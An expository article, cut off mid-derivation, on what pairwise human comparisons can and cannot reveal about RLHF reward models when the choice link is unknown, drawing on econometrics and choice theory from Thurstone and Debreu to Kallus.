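# Identifying reward functions from pairwise comparisons when the choice link is unknown

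## Reward models, pairwise comparisons and the choice link

A reward model is a function that assigns a number to a response according to how well it answers a given prompt. In the family of methods called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers learn this function from judgements about text and then use it to train language models. The judgements are usually comparisons, in which an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers cannot observe the reward itself, so they infer it from the judgements. Psychologists in the 1920s and economists in the 1960s began studying how to recover hidden values from choices, and much of the theory relevant to reward models comes from their work.

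Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the standard pipeline into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on human-written demonstrations. They then collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, to produce responses with high reward-model scores, and penalise it for moving far from a reference policy, typically the model from the first stage.

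Comparisons are popular because it is often easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the method to deep neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and took three to five seconds on average to choose between them. About an hour of such feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

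### How developers fit a reward model

Let x denote the prompt, y₁ and y₀ the two responses, and z the label, which is 1 if the annotator prefers y₁ and 0 otherwise. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models, the prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One response gives only the name Jacob Zuma. The annotator preferred the other, which names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. Labels also come from language models with a suitable prompt, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes.

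The reward model is a function r(x,y). To build one, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. The team behind *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset of human comparisons, did this with a model of 70 billion parameters, reading the score off the model's internal representation at the end of the response. (The same team also trained generative reward models, which write a critique before they give a score.)

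To fit r, one needs a rule that connects scores to labels. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₀ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₀)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Here σ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time, a response that is one unit better wins 73% of the time, and one that is three units better wins 95%. Maximum likelihood then selects the r under which the observed labels are most probable. Equivalently, it minimises the sum over all comparisons of

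−log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)).

Training on each comparison raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, with a gradient of magnitude 1 − σ(winner's score minus loser's score) on each. This magnitude is about 0.05 if the model ranks the pair correctly by three units and about 0.95 if it ranks the pair incorrectly by three units. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still presents this as the standard design.

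### The choice link and where it comes from

The logistic function is one choice among many. The general form is

P(y₁ preferred to y₀ | x) = F(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₀)),

where F is the choice link, an increasing function that turns a difference in reward into a probability. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, also require that F(t) = 1 − F(−t), which says that swapping the two responses swaps their chances of winning. It follows that F(0) = ½. An annotator who tends to favour whichever response comes first would violate this condition, but if the developer shuffles the order at random and ignores position afterwards, the averaged link satisfies it again.

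Where does F come from? The standard answer is the random utility model. Suppose the annotator perceives each response's reward with some noise:

U₁ = r(x,y₁) + ε₁ and U₀ = r(x,y₀) + ε₀,

and picks the response with the larger U. The annotator then picks y₁ exactly when ε₀ − ε₁ is smaller than r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₀). The probability of this event is the cumulative distribution function of ε₀ − ε₁, evaluated at the reward difference. So F is the distribution function of the noise difference, and an assumption about the link amounts to an assumption about noise.

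The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a model of this kind in 1927, with independent normal noise. If each ε has standard deviation s, the difference between two of them has standard deviation s√2, and the link is F(t) = Φ(t/(s√2)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Statisticians call this the probit link.

The Bradley–Terry model results from a different noise distribution, the Gumbel, whose distribution function is exp(−e^(−ε)). The calculation is short. Fix ε₁ at some value s. Then ε₀ is at most s + t with probability exp(−e^(−t)·e^(−s)). Averaging over s with the Gumbel density, and substituting u = e^(−s), gives

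P(ε₀ − ε₁ ≤ t) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−u(1 + e⁻ᵗ)) du = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ),

which is σ(t). McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, a survey of the economics of discrete choice, reports a result in the other direction too: among models with independent and identically distributed noise, only Gumbel noise (which he calls Weibull) yields the logistic form for choices from sets of several alternatives. With pairs alone the converse fails, because other noise distributions also have logistic differences.

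McFadden points out that the noise can be interpreted in two ways. One person may waver from one occasion to the next, or each person may have fixed tastes while the experimenter samples people at random from a population whose tastes differ. The two interpretations are formally equivalent, so F can mix error with real disagreement, and the labels alone do not separate error from disagreement.

McFadden's survey also lists links from other fields, such as the arctangent link, which corresponds to Cauchy noise and approaches certainty very slowly. Reward modelling has also used links other than the plain logistic. Christiano and colleagues assumed that the human answers at random 10% of the time, reasoning that people make some mistakes however large the difference. Their link is 0.05 + 0.9σ(t), which never rises above 95%.

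These differences affect the inferred rewards. Suppose response A beats B in 75% of comparisons, and response C beats D in 90%. The table gives the reward difference each link implies for each pair.

| Link | F(t) | Difference at 75% | Difference at 90% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probit | Φ(t) | 0.67 | 1.28 | 1.90 |
| Logistic | σ(t) | 1.10 | 2.20 | 2.00 |
| Logistic with 10% random answers | 0.05 + 0.9σ(t) | 1.25 | 2.83 | 2.26 |
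| Arctangent | ½ + arctan(t)/π | 1.00 | 3.08 | 3.08 |

The values in the middle columns are in different units in each row, so they can't be compared between rows, but the ratio has no unit and can be. On the same data, C's lead over D is about twice A's lead over B under the logistic link and about three times under the arctangent link.

### Identification and observationally equivalent rewards

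A hundred comparisons give only imprecise estimates of the win rates, and more data would improve them. But if two different rewards imply the same win rate for every pair, no amount of data can distinguish them. Econometricians call the first problem estimation and the second identification. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) defines a parameter as identified if the model and the population distribution of the data determine it uniquely. He observes that identification logically comes before estimation, because we cannot hope to find an estimator that converges to a parameter that isn't identified. Even an identified parameter may take an impractical amount of data to learn.

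For reward models, the population distribution is the exact probability P(y₁ preferred to y₀ | x) for every prompt and pair that the data cover. Two rewards r and r′ are observationally equivalent if each can generate those same probabilities with some link that the assumptions allow. Dufour and Hsiao's entry *Identification* (2008) defines a function of the parameters as identifiable if it takes the same value at all observationally equivalent parameter values. The ranking of two responses can therefore be identified even when their rewards are not.

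One equivalence holds under every link. Add to the reward any function b(x) of the prompt alone:

[r(x,y₁) + b(x)] − [r(x,y₀) + b(x)] = r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₀).

Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the reward differences, and so the choice probabilities, unchanged. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use this to sort rewards into equivalence classes, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the same invariance as a proposition about the preference likelihood. So if a model scores a poem at 3 and a computer program, written for another prompt, at 5, the comparisons give no reason to call the program better. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes this point about datasets that compare poems with poems and code with code, but never poems with code. Christiano and colleagues fixed the free constant in their setting by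 normalising rewards to an average of zero.

If the link is known and strictly increasing, and chains of comparisons connect the responses to each prompt, the reward is determined up to a shift for each prompt. Inverting the link gives r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₀) = F⁻¹(P(y₁ preferred to y₀ | x)) for each compared pair. The logistic link therefore also determines the scale of the reward, but only because specifying that link includes choosing a unit for the noise.

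If the noise is multiplied by a positive number τ, the choice probability becomes F((r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₀))/τ), which stays the same when r and τ are both doubled. The logit model in economics has the same redundant parameter. Bierlaire explains in *Note on the scale parameter* that data determine only its product with the coefficients, so analysts commonly set it to 1, but he warns that it still exists. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that, for reward models with normal noise of unknown size, multiplying the reward and the noise by the same constant leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Bradley–Terry avoids this ambiguity by fixing the noise distribution in advance. The standard Gumbel distribution has a variance of 1.65 (Imbens and Wooldridge, 2007), so the noise in a comparison, which is the difference between two independent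 draws, has a standard deviation of about 1.8. Every Bradley–Terry score is measured relative to that noise. If two teams of annotators share the same underlying rewards but one team's noise is twice as large, separate Bradley–Terry fits would give that team scores half the size.

### Three assumptions about the link

The literature on unknown links relaxes the Bradley–Terry model in steps. In rising order of generality, the assumptions are:

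1. Known link: the analyst specifies F in advance, for instance as the logistic function, and only r is unknown.
2. Common-link assumption: one increasing function F, possibly unknown, applies to every pair, prompt and annotator.
3. Median restriction: the response with the higher reward wins more than half the time, and the noise may otherwise differ from pair to pair.

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, adopts the common-link assumption for training language models. In his model the label is 1 with probability F(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₀)), where F is an unknown distribution function. In random utility terms, the noise can have any shape, but its distribution must not depend on the prompt or the responses. The scale of r cannot be recovered, because a change in F can offset any rescaling. If the responses are varied enough, the ratios between reward differences can still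 be recovered.

The common link can fail when noise varies between responses. In the normal model of Fang and colleagues, each response has its own noise variance. If two pairs both have a reward difference of 1, but the noise difference has standard deviation 0.5 in one and 2 in the other, the better response wins 98% of the time in the first pair and 69% in the second. No single F can give both probabilities for a difference of 1. The median restriction still holds, because both probabilities are above one half.

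McFadden has an older illustration, a choice among a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour and trim. People vary in how much they prefer animals to machines, and this variation affects the choice between the pony and a bicycle but largely cancels when they choose between the bicycles. The amount of noise therefore depends on how alike the options are. This is a reasonable worry about text too, since one pair may be two paraphrases and another two quite different answers. For such cases, McFadden's survey already mentions the maximum score method, which Charles Manski proposed in 1975 and which requires no specific distribution for the noise. Unless the reward has further structure, however, the median restriction determines only the order of the responses, not magnitudes.

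### Linear rewards

Most of the econometric results concern rewards of a simple form, r(x,y) = θ·φ(x,y), where φ(x,y) is a list of measured features of the prompt and response and θ is a list of unknown weights. The reward difference is then

r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₀) = θ·[φ(x,y₁) − φ(x,y₀)],

so the regressors are differences in features. With a logistic link, fitting the reward is ordinary logistic regression of the label on these differences, without an intercept. Suppose the features are the number of factual errors, the length of the response and the topic of the prompt. The topic is the same for both responses, so its difference is always zero, and comparisons carry no information about its weight. This is the prompt shift again in linear form. Likewise, if every pair in the data happened to match in length, the weight on length would go unidentified.

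When F is unknown, P = F(θ·[φ(x,y₁) − φ(x,y₀)]) is a single-index model, in which the features affect the outcome only through one number, the index. Doubling θ and stretching F to match leaves every probability unchanged, so econometricians fix the length of θ, or one of its entries, by convention.

The last layer of a typical reward model has this linear form, computing a weighted sum with the network's internal representation as φ. Liu and colleagues report that this representation has 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2 and 8,192 in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA. Developers usually train the representation along with the weights, whereas in the classical theory the features are a short, fixed list.

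A reward function specifies the order of the responses to a prompt, the ratios of reward differences, and the scale. A Bradley–Terry fit estimates all three, but part of the estimate comes from the logistic link rather than from the annotators. If the link is unknown, how much of the reward function would unlimited comparisons determine, and how quickly can an estimator learn that much from the comparisons a developer can pay for?

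## What a shared but unknown link lets comparisons reveal

Under the common-link assumption, a single win rate says nothing about the size of a reward difference. If annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time, the difference could be any positive number, because one can always stretch the unknown link to fit. Two win rates are more informative. The same increasing function F produced both, so for any responses a, b, c and d,

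P(a over b) ≥ P(c over d) exactly when r(a) − r(b) ≥ r(c) − r(d).

If every comparison uses the same strictly increasing link F, then response a is preferred to b with probability F(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the reward function. Because F is strictly increasing, this probability is at least as high as the probability that c is preferred to d exactly when r(a) − r(b) ≥ r(c) − r(d). Comparisons therefore rank reward differences as well as responses, even when F is unknown.

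"Strictly" matters because if F reached 1 at a difference of 3 and stayed there, the choice would be certain at differences of both 4 and 40, and no amount of data would show which difference was larger.

The two pairs may also belong to different prompts. If annotators choose one poem over another 70% of the time, and one program over another equally often, the two reward differences are equal. All prompts therefore share one unit of reward, though each still has its own free constant.

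### Three responses, and what a fourth adds

A ranking of differences is less than the differences themselves. Take three responses to one prompt, with these win rates:

P(A over B) = 0.73, P(B over C) = 0.60, P(A over C) = 0.80.

A logistic link fits these win rates well. It implies reward differences of ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 0.99 between A and B and ln(0.60/0.40) ≈ 0.41 between B and C. These add up to 1.40, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of 0.80 for A over C. The first difference is about 2.45 times the second.

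Now drop the logistic assumption. Call the ratio ρ, and use the gap between B and C as the unit, so that the three gaps are 1, ρ and ρ + 1. A link fits if it satisfies

F(0) = 0.50, F(1) = 0.60, F(ρ) = 0.73 and F(ρ + 1) = 0.80.

For every ρ above 1, these points rise from left to right. We can join them with straight lines, continue the curve upwards towards 1, and define the negative half by F(−t) = 1 − F(t). The result is an increasing, symmetric link that reproduces all three win rates exactly, whether ρ is 1.01 or 100. Only ratios of 1 or less are impossible, because 0.73 is greater than 0.60.

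Davidson and Marschak (1958) worked out the general three-option case in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*. A common link exists for three options exactly when the win rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, meaning that if a beats b at least half the time and b beats c at least half the time, then a beats c at least as often as the larger of those two rates. In the example, no common link would have fitted if A had beaten C only 70% of the time. When the condition holds, the inequalities give only a range for the middle option's position. With C at 0 and A at 1, B can lie anywhere below ½.

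More responses narrow the range. Suppose there is a response D for which

P(A over D) = P(D over B) = 0.62.

Equal win rates mean equal gaps, so D lies exactly halfway between A and B. Each half of that gap is larger than the gap between B and C, because 0.62 exceeds 0.60, so ρ > 2. Suppose two more responses divide the gap between A and B into three steps, each with a win rate of 0.58. Each step is then smaller than the gap between B and C, because 0.58 is less than 0.60, so ρ < 3. The comparisons therefore place ρ between 2 and 3 without using a formula for the link.

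The analyst can continue with finer steps by choosing a win rate slightly above one half, building a chain of responses in which each beats the next at that rate, and counting how many steps fit between A and B and how many between B and C. Suppose the annotators follow the logistic link, with the gaps computed above, but the analyst does not know this. The counts would be as follows.

| Win rate per step | Steps from B up to A | Steps from C up to B | Bounds on the ratio |
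|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | between 12 and 13 | between 5 and 6 | 2.00 to 2.60 |
| 0.51 | between 24 and 25 | between 10 and 11 | 2.18 to 2.50 |
| 0.505 | between 49 and 50 | between 20 and 21 | 2.33 to 2.50 |
| 0.501 | between 248 and 249 | between 101 and 102 | 2.43 to 2.47 |

Given enough responses and exact win rates for all of them, the bounds close in on 2.45 and the ratio is identified. This would be impractical as an estimation procedure, because telling a win rate of 0.51 from 0.50 by two standard errors takes about 10,000 comparisons of a single pair, and telling 0.501 from 0.50 takes about a million.

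Restricting the shape of the link also narrows the range. Suppose the noise difference has a density that peaks at zero and falls away on both sides, as it does for the logistic, probit and arctangent links. Then the slope of F decreases above zero. In the three-response example, the average slope of F is 0.10 between 0 and 1, 0.13/(ρ − 1) between 1 and ρ, and 0.07 over the last unit. These slopes decline only if ρ lies between 2.30 and about 2.86. A population split into two camps could violate the single-peak assumption, but this assumption is still far weaker than specifying the noise distribution.

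### Debreu's theorem

So far we have assumed a common link. In *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958), the economist Gerard Debreu instead started from the win rates and gave conditions under which a reward function and a common link must exist. Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, states the theorem for a set of options and a function P with P(a over b) + P(b over a) = 1. The theorem has two conditions.

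- Quadruple condition: for all a, b, c and d, P(a over b) ≥ P(c over d) if and only if P(a over c) ≥ P(b over d).
- Solvability: if P(a over b) ≥ π ≥ P(a over c) for some probability π strictly between 0 and 1, then there is an option e with P(a over e) = π.

If both hold, there is a function r such that P(a over b) ≥ P(c over d) exactly when r(a) − r(b) ≥ r(c) − r(d). As Davidson and Marschak note, r is then unique up to a linear transformation. Any other function that does the job has the form αr + β with α > 0 (an increasing linear map plus a constant, which mathematicians call a positive affine transformation). The proportions of the reward are identified, and its scale and zero point are free. (Davidson and Marschak's own summary of Debreu adds a third condition, that P(a over c) should vary continuously with P(a over b) and P(b over c).)

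Moving two terms across the inequality r(a) − r(b) ≥ r(c) − r(d) gives r(a) − r(c) ≥ r(b) − r(d), so every common-link model satisfies the quadruple condition. The condition implies strong stochastic transitivity, but the converse fails, so a common link is a stronger assumption than strong stochastic transitivity.

Ryan (2018), in *Stochastic Expected Utility for Binary Choice*, has an example in which win rates behave well in every obvious respect and still no common link fits. Give each option a quality q between 0 and 1, and let the better of two options win with probability

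½ + ½ · (better q)² · (better q − worse q).

Suppose raising an option's quality q always improves its chances of winning, but a given gap in quality is easier to detect near the top of the range than near the bottom. This might happen if annotators discriminate finely between good answers and lump bad ones together. Take four options with q equal to 1, 7/8, 1/2 and 0. The first beats the second with probability 0.5625, and the third beats the fourth with the same probability. The quadruple condition then requires the first to beat the third exactly as often as the second beats the fourth, but these probabilities are 0.75 and about 0.83. Relabelling quality on a different scale cannot remove this violation, because the condition refers only to win rates.

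Solvability, which guarantees that the intermediate responses needed for halving and step-counting exist, isn't necessary for a common link. Ryan (2015) gives a model on the interval from 0 to 1 in which the win rate of the better option jumps from ½ straight to above ¾. No pair has a win rate of 0.6, yet a common link describes the model perfectly. But we can't simply drop solvability, because Dana Scott showed in 1964 that the quadruple condition alone does not guarantee a common link.

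A finite set of responses with differing win rates cannot satisfy solvability exactly, because it has only finitely many win rates. For finite sets, Davidson and Marschak suggest working directly with the inequalities. Ten responses, for example, form 45 pairs, and ranking the 45 win rates gives a list of linear inequalities in the ten unknown rewards. The next step is to check whether the list has a solution. If it does, it usually has many, so the comparisons narrow the rewards only to a region, as in the example of A, B and C. Equal spacing is an exception, because if A beats D exactly as often as D beats B, these three responses are enough to fix the ratio of the two reward gaps at 1.

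There is a further limit on the uniqueness claim, which Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, spell out. It holds only within the format of differences. Define s(a) = exp(r(a)). Then

r(a) − r(b) ≥ r(c) − r(d) exactly when s(a)/s(b) ≥ s(c)/s(d),

so s represents the same win rates through ratios. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 become strengths of about 1, 2.7 and 7.4. The first set is equally spaced and the second is not, and s is not an affine transformation of r. The claim that one improvement is twice as large as another therefore rests on the convention that the link acts on differences.

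### Kallus's theorem and Cauchy's equation

Debreu's theorem concerns a single set of options that can all be compared with one another. Preference data for language models consist of many prompts, each with a few responses. Kallus proves a uniqueness result for this setting in Theorem 3 of his paper. He states it for scores derived from a policy, but the argument also applies to reward functions.

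Suppose the true reward is r* with link F*, and a rival reward r with another link F gives the same win rate for every pair in the data. Then F*(true gap) = F(rival gap), and inverting F* gives

true gap = m(rival gap),

where m is an increasing function, the same for all prompts and pairs. If m could be any increasing function, the data would rank the gaps and do no more.

Chains of three responses restrict m. Let y₁, y₂ and y₃ answer the same prompt, and let the rival reward put a gap of u between y₁ and y₂ and a gap of v between y₂ and y₃. The rival gap between y₁ and y₃ is then u + v. True gaps also add up along the chain, so

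m(u) + m(v) = m(u + v).

This is Cauchy's functional equation. It has nonlinear solutions on the whole real line, but none of them is monotone. Setting v = 0 gives m(0) = 0. Adding n copies of a gap s gives m(ns) = n·m(s), and hence m(s/n) = m(s)/n, so m is proportional to its argument at every rational multiple of s. Since m is increasing and there are rational multiples of s arbitrarily close to any point, m must lie on the same line everywhere else too. So m(t) = at for some constant a.

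For each prompt x, we can choose a reference response y₀ and define b(x) = r*(x,y₀) − a·r(x,y₀). Then r*(x,y) = a·r(x,y) + b(x) for every response y the data cover. The constant a is the same for all prompts because m is. The true reward r* and its rival r therefore give the same ratios between reward differences, where each difference is between two responses to the same prompt.

The argument needs the equation to hold at enough values of u and v. Kallus's richness condition requires a single δ > 0 that works for every candidate reward in the model class. If u and u + v are both smaller in size than the largest gap a candidate assigns, and v is smaller in size than δ, then some prompt must have three responses with gaps of exactly u and v under that candidate, and the data must cover all three pairs. The steps v only need to be available up to δ because several small steps add up to a larger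 one.

Kallus assumes a finite set of possible responses for simplicity, so each prompt has only finitely many gaps. The continuum of gaps therefore has to come from variation across prompts, which works only because all prompts share a link. If each prompt had its own link, the equation would have to hold within each prompt separately.

The condition fails when each prompt has only two responses. There is then no chain, and as Kallus observes, the only remaining restriction on m is that m(−t) = −m(t). Cubing satisfies this restriction. If we replace every gap g with g³ and the link F(t) with F(∛t), every win rate stays the same, but a gap that was twice as large as another becomes eight times as large. Adding more prompts with two responses each would not help. With three responses per prompt, cubing no longer works, because two gaps of 1 add up to a gap of 2, but 1³ + 1³ = 2 and 2³ = 8.

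Three responses are also not enough if annotators compare only y₁ with y₂ and y₂ with y₃. One can then transform those two reward gaps independently, because no comparison constrains the gap between y₁ and y₃. A chain of comparisons connecting the responses determines the reward if the link is known, but the comparisons must form loops if it is unknown.

Too few distinct gaps cause the other failure. Suppose every prompt has three responses with true rewards 0, 1 and 3, and annotators compare all pairs. The only positive gaps are 1, 2 and 3, so Cauchy's equation reduces to the single requirement m(1) + m(2) = m(3). Rewards of 0, 1 and 2.1 satisfy it, and so do rewards of 0, 1 and 50. Adding more prompts with the same true rewards does not help, because each one repeats the earlier example of A, B and C.

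The richness condition is sufficient for identification, but other structure can take its place. If every candidate reward is linear in measured features, and a rival with weights θ is observationally equivalent to the true reward with weights θ*, then m(θ·d) = θ*·d for every feature difference d in the data. As d grows steadily in a fixed direction with θ·d ≠ 0, θ·d and θ*·d grow in proportion, so m must be linear over that range, even with only two responses per prompt. This argument uses the linear form of the reward in place of the earlier chains. That linearity is an assumption about responses and does not come from annotators' choices.

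### Two near-identical responses

All of this depends on the common link, and there is an easy way to put pressure on it. Take a clean response C and a copy T that differs only in a misspelt word. Take a third response S, which answers the same question in a different style and is about as good. Nearly everyone who sees C beside T picks C, because the two are otherwise the same and the typo settles the matter. Between C and S opinion is split, and the typo barely changes that. Plausible win rates (invented for illustration) are

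P(C over T) = 0.95, P(T over S) = 0.53, P(C over S) = 0.55.

If all the comparisons share one link, C's reward is well above T's and T's is slightly above S's, so C should beat S at least 95% of the time, but it wins only 55%. These win rates violate strong stochastic transitivity, so no reward function with a common link can reproduce them. A Bradley–Terry model fitted only to the first pair, C and T, would estimate that the typo lowers the reward by 2.9 units, more than seven times the gap that a 60% win rate implies.

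The comparisons still reveal the order of the responses. C beats T, T beats S, and C beats S, each more than half the time, as the median restriction requires. But a higher win rate doesn't imply a larger difference in reward.

McFadden's example of the pony and bicycles has the same structure. Baccelli and Mongin trace it to a letter from the statistician Leonard Savage to the psychologist Duncan Luce. In Savage's version, one bicycle is better than the other, and the boy never hesitates between them. Ryan (2015) describes the general pattern as a major limitation of common-link models: people rarely choose an option that is plainly worse than the alternative in some respect and better in none, however small the loss.

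One repair is to let the amount of noise depend on how alike the two options are. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, study models in which the probability of choosing a over b is an increasing function of

(r(a) − r(b)) / d(a,b),

where d measures how different the options are and obeys the rules of a distance, including the triangle inequality. Such a model can accommodate the typo. Use a logistic function for the link, and set the distance from S to each of the other two responses at 1. The win rates then put C ahead of S by 0.20 and T ahead of S by 0.12. The typo costs the remaining 0.08, and a win rate of 95% for so small a difference requires a distance of about 0.03 between C and T, which seems right for two texts that differ in one word.

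He and Natenzon prove that these models have only one testable implication, a weaker form of transitivity that they call moderate. Roughly, if a beats b and b beats c, then a should beat c by more than the weaker of those two results. In the example, 0.55 is more than 0.53, so the win rates pass. But because the distance in the denominator is unknown, a higher win rate may mean a larger difference in reward or only a closer resemblance. The analyst can therefore no longer rank the differences by ranking the win rates, and the proportions were derived from that ranking. Recovering them would require knowing the distance, or at least restricting it, and there is no agreed measure of it for pairs of texts.

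A less ambitious response is to exclude near-duplicates from the data and assume that the remaining pairs share a link. This may be reasonable if those pairs are about equally dissimilar. The typo example is only a thought experiment, so how far real annotation data meet the quadruple condition has to be tested empirically.

### Does a choice probability measure strength of preference?

The typo suggests a broader objection, that a choice probability measures how easily people can tell two options apart rather than how much better one of them is. The history of the method gives this objection some support. Gustav Fechner and later psychophysicists built scales of sensation, such as loudness, by treating differences that people notice equally often as equal. They wanted to measure ease of discrimination. Davidson and Marschak applied the idea to utility and kept an old caveat from the psychologists,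 that the rule applies "unless noticed always or never". A person always takes six cents over five, and always takes a large sum over nothing. Both probabilities are 1, so the rule would make the two differences equal, which Davidson and Marschak call "intuitively absurd".

They avoided the problem by assuming that every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. They thought the theorem might instead exclude the extreme cases, but they did not attempt this and warned that the change might not be trivial. Excluding those cases would not cover the typo anyway, because its win rate is 95%.

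Baccelli and Mongin take the objection further in discussing the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who, with Luce, moved freely between choice probabilities and preference differences. They point out that conditions such as Debreu's concern only choice probabilities. A theorem can establish a scale that represents those probabilities, but its premises don't imply that intervals on the scale measure strength of preference. They add that theorists introduced random choice to describe people who have no settled preferences, or who have them but make mistakes in acting on them, and that it would be strange to attribute a precise ordering of preference differences to such people.

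When the randomness comes from differences between annotators, each with fixed tastes, a win rate measures how many annotators prefer an option, not how much they care. For example, 95% may prefer one date format to another but hardly care, while 60% prefer one piece of medical advice to another and care a great deal. A common link would still assign the date formats a larger difference in reward than the medical advice.

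Luce and Suppes defended the idea of a numerical scale of strength in a 1965 passage quoted in *Beyond choice*, a study of ways to measure strength of preference. They wrote that the idea was "much too appealing to be abruptly dropped" and that every theory they reviewed contained it. This explains why the idea persists but gives little reason to believe it. Baccelli and Mongin report that Luce and Suppes conceded they could not fully accommodate Savage's example.

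A better reply appeals to the random utility model, which assumes that r(x,y) is the value people perceive, apart from noise. If the noise has the same distribution for every pair, then a larger difference in value produces a higher win rate, and Debreu's scale is the scale of value. On this view, Savage's bicycles and the typo are cases where the noise differs between pairs. The quadruple condition can expose such cases, as the typo example shows, so reading probabilities as strengths has at least some empirical content.

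The reply works only if the noise is constant on the scale of value, and the data may not reveal when it isn't. Suppose people judge by eye which of two piles of coins is larger. They tell 20 coins from 10 about as easily as 200 from 100, because their errors are roughly proportional to the size of the pile. The win rates then depend on the ratio of the two amounts, or equivalently on the difference in their logarithms, so they satisfy the quadruple condition perfectly. Debreu's theorem therefore gives the logarithm of the number of coins, a scale on which piles of 10, 100 and 1,000 are equally spaced. Someone who wanted the money would not value the piles that way, but no further comparisons of piles could reveal the discrepancy. The theorem identifies the scale on which annotators' noise is constant. Treating that as the scale of value is a further assumption, and for judgements of text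 we have no way to check it comparable to counting the coins.

Other kinds of data could test that assumption. *Beyond choice* elicits judgements of strength directly, in addition to choices. Baccelli and Mongin prefer an older proposal by Suppes and Muriel Winet, in which people choose between exchanges. For example, a person who owns a toaster and a floor waxer decides whether to trade the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender, and the decision reveals which improvement that person values more. Baccelli and Mongin cautiously conclude that this procedure yields differences in preference from choices. Ordinary pairwise labels don't include choices of this kind, but to collect them for a reward model, one could show an annotator two drafts, each with a proposed revision, and ask which revision to accept if only one is allowed.

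## Which uses of a reward need its order, its proportions or its scale

Sufficiently varied comparisons determine the proportions of a reward under the common-link assumption, but generally only its order under the median restriction. They don't determine its scale under either assumption. Whether the missing information matters depends on how the developer uses the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test: data are sufficient for a use if every reward consistent with the data gives the same result in that use. The table applies this test to four uses.

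| Use | What the developer must know | Changes to the reward that make no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of n responses to a prompt | Order | Any increasing transformation, which may differ between prompts |
| Choosing between gambles over responses to one prompt | Proportions within the prompt | A positive factor and a shift for that prompt |
| Maximising average reward under one divergence budget for all prompts | Proportions within and across prompts | One positive factor for all prompts, and a shift for each |
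| Maximising reward minus a fixed multiple of the divergence | Proportions and scale | A shift for each prompt |

### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, the system draws n responses to a prompt, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 lead to the same choice as scores of 0, 1 and 50. *Whether or Where?* (2026) derives a formula that makes the invariance explicit. Let U be the probability that a fresh response scores below a given one. That response beats n − 1 independent rivals with probability Uⁿ⁻¹, so the average true reward of the winner is

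n · E[R · Uⁿ⁻¹],

where R is a response's true reward and the average runs over all responses the policy might produce. The score enters only through U, which no increasing transformation can change. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) likewise argues that a reward known up to an increasing transformation is enough for optimisation by sampling.

But the order doesn't show how much the winner gains. A developer deciding whether 16 more samples are worth generating needs to know how large the improvement would be.

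### Gambles over responses

When policies sample their responses, the choice between them can depend on the proportions of the reward as well as its order. Take the earlier responses A, B and C, in descending order of reward, and let ρ be the gap between A and B divided by the gap between B and C. One policy always answers with B. Another answers with A 40% of the time and with C otherwise. If C has reward 0 and B has reward 1, then A has reward 1 + ρ, and the second policy has the higher average reward when 0.4(1 + ρ) > 1, that is, when ρ > 1.5. The three win rates alone allowed any ρ above 1, so they could not determine which policy was better. The extra responses narrowed ρ to between 2 and 3, which is enough to show that the second policy is better.

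Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that, in general, preferences between gambles determine the reward up to a positive factor and a shift if they follow average reward. Here, however, the proportions come from how often annotators choose one response over another, and the resulting scale may not be the right one for taking averages. In the coin-pile example, a policy that maximised the average logarithm of the number of coins would be more cautious than one that maximised the average number of coins.

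### A penalty with a fixed coefficient

The usual RLHF objective for a prompt x is to choose the policy π that maximises

Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y) − β Σ_y π(y|x) log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from the reference policy π_ref. It is zero when the two policies agree, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The coefficient β > 0 is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence.

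To find the maximum, define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β).

Taking logarithms gives r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z(x) − β Σ_y π(y|x) log(π(y|x)/π*(y|x)).

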